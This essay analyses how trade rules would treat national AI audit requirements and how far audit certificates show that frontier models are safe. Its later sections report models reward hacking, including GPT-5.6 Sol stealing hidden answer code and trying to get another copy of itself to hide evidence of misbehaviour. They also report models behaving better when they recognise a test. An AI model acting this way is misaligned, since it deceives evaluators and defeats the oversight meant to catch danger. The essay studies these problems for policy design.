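Trager and colleagues' rule about "any AI involved in product development" would be the hardest to defend under the necessity test. Banning a water pump because its designers used an uncertified model would be very restrictive and do little to protect the pump's buyers. The rule's supporters would have to show that it put enough pressure on the uncertified country to make its AI developers safer.

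### Turtles and gambling

Governments often lose WTO cases because of how they apply a rule, even when the panel has accepted the rule's aim. Even a necessary measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or serve as a disguised restriction on trade.

The closest precedent for certifying countries is a United States ban on wild shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. Shrimp nets can drown turtles, so American law also requires many fishing boats to use a device that lets the turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained about the ban.

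In 1998, the Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but ruled against how the United States had pursued it. American officials had in effect required other countries to copy the American programme, without considering whether a different one might work as well. They had given countries in the Caribbean region three years to adapt but the Asian countries only about four months. Countries they turned down had no proper hearing or appeal. American officials had also refused shrimp caught with the approved device if it came from an uncertified country.

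The last point is a serious problem for the plan to certify countries for AI, because the plan would shut out even a careful developer in an uncertified country.

But the United States was able to keep its shrimp law. It began to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, offered help with the devices and tried to negotiate a turtle agreement with the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again, but the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme in 2001. An AI agreement could follow this example by giving rejected countries reasons and an appeal, and by letting a developer in an uncertified country qualify through an audit of its own. But letting developers qualify individually would take some pressure off their governments to set up regulators.

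The United States lost another case because it couldn't show that it treated American and foreign companies alike. Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that American laws kept its gambling websites out of the United States. The United States had opened "other recreational services" to foreign suppliers in the 1990s and said it had never meant to include gambling, but the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the commitment covered it. Governments made most of their commitments on services long before anyone sold a frontier model, so they could be similarly surprised by what those commitments cover in AI.

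The Appellate Body also accepted that the United States needed its gambling laws to protect public morals and public order. But another American law appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races over the internet, and the United States couldn't show that foreign and domestic companies faced the same ban. Canada would risk the same result if it enforced the audit rule strictly against foreign developers while giving a Canadian developer extra time.

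### National security

Canada might try to avoid all this by calling uncertified models a security threat, since the WTO agreements let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues quote this wording in support of their plan but don't discuss how panels have interpreted it.

The WTO's security exception gives governments a lot of discretion, but only in certain circumstances. These include dealings in nuclear materials, supplies for the military, and action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Members may also act to meet their obligations under the UN Charter. In 2019, a panel rejected Russia's claim that a government alone decides whether these circumstances exist. Russia still won, because it had imposed its restrictions on Ukrainian trade during a real emergency between the two countries.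 In 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because the United States had not imposed them during such an emergency. The United States replied that the WTO has no authority to review a member's security decisions.

A permanent audit rule that covers models from friendly countries would be hard to describe as an emergency measure. The exception would be more useful for a temporary ban on one country's models during a serious conflict with that country. Under the TBT Agreement, Canada can defend a security rule for goods without an emergency, because the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of technical rules. The rule would then have to pass a necessity test.

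### Can an auditor ask for the code?

Source-code clauses in some newer trade agreements restrict governments more than the WTO agreements do. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, no member may demand access to another member's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling the software. An American developer could use this clause against Canada's law if the audit required access to the developer's code.

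Many model tests don't require access to source code. An auditor can check whether a model will help with a pathogen by asking it questions, and the developer can switch off the safeguards without handing over any code. An audit of the developer's safety controls is more likely to cause a dispute. To check whether a training system can reach the internet, for example, the auditor may need to read the code that runs it.

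It is less clear whether the clause covers model weights. Source code normally means instructions that a programmer can read and edit, whereas weights are numbers that training produces. Weights probably aren't source code, and it would be a stretch to call them an algorithm expressed in source code. But the negotiators didn't write the clause with weights in mind, and there seems to be no ruling on the question.

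Under an exception in the USMCA clause, regulators may require a company to make its code available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian regulator could use this exception to investigate a particular incident. Canada would find it harder to use for a routine audit of every model before sale, especially if a private auditor did the work, since the exception refers to a regulatory body. Canada could reduce the risk of falling outside the exception by having the regulator order each inspection and appoint the auditor to act for it.

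Canada could also rely on the general exceptions in the WTO's services agreement, which the USMCA applies to digital trade. These involve the same necessity test. The USMCA's security exception is broader than the WTO's because it doesn't list the circumstances in which a country can use it.

The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Canada, Japan, Australia and the UK, has a narrower source-code clause that covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A large group of WTO members has been negotiating rules on electronic commerce, but the text they settled in 2024 has no source-code clause, according to the WTO.

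### What members have said about AI rules

In March 2022, in the WTO committee that oversees the TBT Agreement, China asked the EU to remove a power in the draft AI Act that let regulators see the source code of AI systems. It also thought the Act's definition of AI was too broad. According to Azevedo, the EU replied that regulators would need the code to check whether a high-risk system met the rules, and would have to give reasons for each request. China later questioned the Act's conformity assessments and penalties, and the discussions continued until June 2023.

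Members have raised AI rules in the committee, but this exchange was about the EU's plans for high-risk systems, not compulsory audits of frontier models. Azevedo found the committee's discussions of AI superficial and noted that governments often settle the details in private.

The committee continued its work on the subject in 2025 with a session on emerging technologies, including AI, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. The WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026) reported that the committee discussed 79 trade concerns of all kinds at its hundredth meeting, in November 2026.

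These talks usually keep disagreements from reaching a ruling. According to the WTO, members have notified about 56,000 technical measures since 1995 and raised concerns about roughly 830, but only 11 disputes led to a ruling. That record may be harder to repeat for AI. Lachmann (2025) studied trade concerns about digital products and found that a growing number didn't fit the view that dialogue calms tensions. China, the EU and the United States were prominent in these concerns.

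An audit rule that applied only to online services might never come before this committee, because the services agreement does not require governments to notify each other of drafts. But 72 governments have promised to publish draft licensing rules for services and consider comments on them, so foreign developers may still get a chance to object.

### Who could enforce a ruling?

If talks failed and a panel ruled against Canada, Canada could appeal. The Appellate Body has not been able to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments to it. A government that loses can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void". WTO members have done this 25 times, including four in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Many other losing governments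 have chosen not to appeal.

Canada, China, the EU, Japan and several other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so China could get a final ruling against Canada's audit law. The United States hasn't joined, so Canada could block an American victory by appealing, even though most of the developers affected would probably be American. The United States might not file a complaint anyway, since it can threaten tariffs instead.

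Even a final ruling may not change a large country's behaviour. After the gambling case, the United States kept its ban. In 2007, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a tiny amount for the American economy. A small country that wins a case against a large market's audit rule could likewise find that the rule stays in place.

The trading system weakened further on 30 March 2026, when a WTO ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, lapsed. The ban had been in place since 1998, but members couldn't agree to renew it at a conference in Cameroon. Developing countries worried about lost revenue, while richer ones wanted to keep digital trade free of duties.

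The ban never stopped a country from requiring audits, so its end doesn't make Canada's law any easier to defend. Its end does remove one obstacle for a country that wants to tax downloads of uncertified models instead of barring them, but the tax might be too small to persuade a developer to get certified. In the earlier example, the mid-sized market brings the developer $1.2 billion a year in revenue. Even if all of that came from downloads, a 20% duty would cost the developer at most $240 million, a fifth of the price of the certificate. The country would also have to avoid favouring some foreign suppliers over others.

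Many countries couldn't use such a duty. By May 2026, 60 WTO members had agreed to ban such duties permanently among themselves, according to the Mail & Guardian. Canada also promised in the USMCA not to charge customs duties on digital products from the United States, where most frontier developers are.

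## Would a recognised certificate show that a system is safe?

A country could write an audit rule that is upheld in every trade dispute and still learn little about the models it admits. Foreign regulators and buyers often see only the certificate. Its value depends on whether the auditor was free to report unfavourable findings, whether the tests measured the real danger, and whether the developer has changed the model since the audit.

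### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from Gujarat, in western India, where since 1996 plants with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. A plant could often buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, even though auditors had to renew their licences every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

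Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the usual price.
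- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The worst results were for particulates. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, but standard audits reported that only 7% did.

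The new system made auditors 80% less likely to file a false report of compliance, which would bring the 29% down to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants cut emissions the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state.

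This is stronger evidence than the studies of ISO 14001, because Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned plants to the new system. But they tested the four changes as a package, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed. Copying only the cheapest one into an AI law would therefore be risky.

Well-known certifiers can fail too. PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, and the resulting certificate let it sell the implants throughout the EU. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected the implants or PIP's business records, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. In 2010, French officials found that PIP had been using industrial silicone.

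The business records could have exposed the fraud. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. To use invented figures, if each implant held 300 grams of gel, three tonnes would fill 10,000 implants. An auditor who saw purchases of three tonnes and sales of 40,000 implants would know that something was wrong.

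The European court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to arrive unannounced, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it too, and the French criminal courts agreed. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that France's highest court nevertheless held in 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections. EU law now requires at least one unannounced audit of manufacturers of such devices every five years.

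The Illinois law on frontier AI contains some of these safeguards. The developer still hires and pays its auditor, but the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must also give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor entitled to the same material at PIP could have checked the silicone purchases.

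Illinois would find it harder to copy Gujarat's repeat visits. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports (DLA Piper, 2026), so officials may not know which findings to check. Developers also don't have to hire an auditor until at least January 2028. The White House accord has even fewer safeguards, because it lets each company choose its auditor and sets no test of the auditor's independence.

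Evaluators already feel pressure to please developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws on auditors, has heard some say they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the bond market before 2008, when sellers could shop for a good rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups access.

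A common pool of money would remove much of the pressure only if the developers didn't decide who received it. Hassabis's proposed standards body would go further, because industry would fund it collectively and developers couldn't choose another examiner for the American market.

Mutual recognition lets developers look abroad for a lenient auditor, but it could also make it more practical to assign auditors at random, because the pool of auditors would be larger than in any one country.

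The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy, because two honest evaluators of a frontier model may not agree on what counts as an accurate result. In Gujarat, the engineers could repeat a smoke measurement with the same equipment and compare the readings.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The test contains more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

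GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored cheating attempts (METR, 2026).

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
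| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can reliably measure |

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, so its time horizon is shorter than those tasks. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70%, so its horizon is longer than the tasks. If the evaluator excludes the four attempts that involved cheating, the model succeeds on three out of six, so its horizon is about the length of the tasks.

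There are reasons for each way of scoring cheating. A company that wants to know whether the model can complete tasks without cheating should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about hacking might want to give the model some credit for finding a hole in the test, since a criminal wouldn't care about the rules. But stealing the answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out.

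If a certificate required a time horizon below 40 hours, one auditor could pass GPT-5.6 Sol and another could fail it using the same records. METR didn't consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. That conclusion seems reasonable, but a foreign regulator would notice that OpenAI had supplied part of the evidence.

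Regulators could set the scoring rule before the test and require auditors to publish the result under each alternative rule. This would make certificates comparable, though it wouldn't show which result best predicted the danger. Test designers can also fix loopholes in the tests that models exploit, but a more capable model may find new ones.

A test also covers only the situations its designers thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when evaluators test a system of several agents rather than a single model.

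### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI placed models in situations where they could secretly break rules or withhold information. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly.

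A certificate can mislead if a product behaves differently during testing than in use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model could learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

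A model could pass an audit because it is safe or because it is good at hiding misbehaviour. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

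Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. Evaluators of AI could similarly use records from a developer's staff and customers to compare how the model behaves in real use with how it behaves in tests. They could also read the model's reasoning, provided the developer hasn't trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. METR says testing a model just before release can't rule out evasion, because ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

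### A certificate that outlasts the model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. If a new model took the lead in the field every seven weeks, the lead would change about 22 times before the certificate expired.

This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem. A model doesn't become less safe when a rival overtakes it, and its certificate could still help customers who keep using the model. But regulators know least about the newest models, which are also the most capable. If an audit took four weeks and started on the day of release, a model that led for seven weeks would spend more than half that time without a certificate. Auditing the model before release would close this gap, but every extra week of testing would delay the sale.

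Frequent patches make IT products hard to certify, and AI systems have the same problem, so certifying each version may never be quick enough. One alternative is to audit a company's safety controls and certify its process. The certificate then stays valid when the company releases a new model, as long as it follows the same procedures.

Illinois has chosen roughly this approach. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the annual audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal compliance controls.

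The PIP breast implant case shows what a regulator can miss by certifying a process. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that the company's role as certifier was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about an approved gel and hid the evidence of an unapproved one.

The EU's AI Act relies on similar checks for some high-risk systems. When an outside certifier examines a biometric system, it assesses the provider's quality management and technical documentation (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). For most of the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in education and employment, providers assess themselves.

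A process audit would be more convincing if the auditor also picked a few models without warning and tested them. The auditor could also check the records for mismatches. If a developer's chips had run for 100 million hours and its declared training and test runs accounted for only 70 million, the auditor should ask how the other 30 million were used. Like the silicone purchases, the gap wouldn't prove fraud, but the auditor would know where to look.

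The other option is to certify a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs already prepare safety cases. An AI developer might argue that its model can't help a beginner break into a bank because it failed 100 attempts in testing, has no internet access and refuses such requests. If the developer later gave the model internet access, part of the argument would no longer hold. The developer would have to revise the case before releasing the update, and the auditor would check the revision without starting again.

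The auditor could also attach conditions to the certificate. For example, it might lapse automatically if the model scored above a set threshold on a hacking test, or if anyone found a way round its safeguards in less than a day.

A safety case is reliable only if people have tried hard to find its flaws. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer with a launch date would be tempted to make the same assumption about its system, so the auditor should try to disprove the case rather than just check that it is complete.

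Safety cases would also make recognition harder. A score on a common test fits in a short summary, but a foreign regulator might need to read hundreds of confidential pages to judge a safety case. Many regulators would probably accept the auditor's word instead, so it would again matter who chose the auditor.

### Who could do the work

Few organisations can do all of this. Accounting firms and certifiers know how to examine a company's controls, but most have little experience of testing frontier models. Specialist groups such as METR know how to test the models but have less experience of examining controls. Government institutes such as Britain's AISI can also handle secret material, but they can't audit every developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, says in its guidelines that a proper evaluation can need experts in cybersecurity, privacy,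 mental health and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

Suppose eight developers each release four major models a year, and each audit occupies one team for four weeks. The 32 audits would take 128 team-weeks. Five teams each working 46 weeks a year could provide 230, which would be enough. But if separate specialists had to spend four weeks each on cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, the audits would take 384 team-weeks, more than the five teams could provide. And if only one of the teams could do the biology tests, it would have to do all of them, even if audits were meant to be assigned at random.

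Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms available in the first year of their experiment. Laws that guaranteed steady work might attract more auditors to AI, but they could also make the work less useful. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

Making auditors liable for their mistakes would give them a reason to be thorough, but it might also drive some away. Jones Day wrote in 2019 that the French rulings could add to the shortage of certifiers for medical devices. An AI auditor that might have to pay for a catastrophe could find it very hard to get insurance. Governments could cap auditors' liability for honest mistakes and leave them fully liable if they skipped agreed checks.

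Even a skilled auditor needs access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, its unedited reasoning and a separate version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also answered questions about its risks and told METR about internal incidents. This is much more than an ordinary customer gets, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. The same condition applied to METR's evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

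METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review. Both sides understood informally that the review was only meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on such information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A government would need to remove that right before recognising evaluations of this kind. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether a good result left out conclusions that the developer had blocked.
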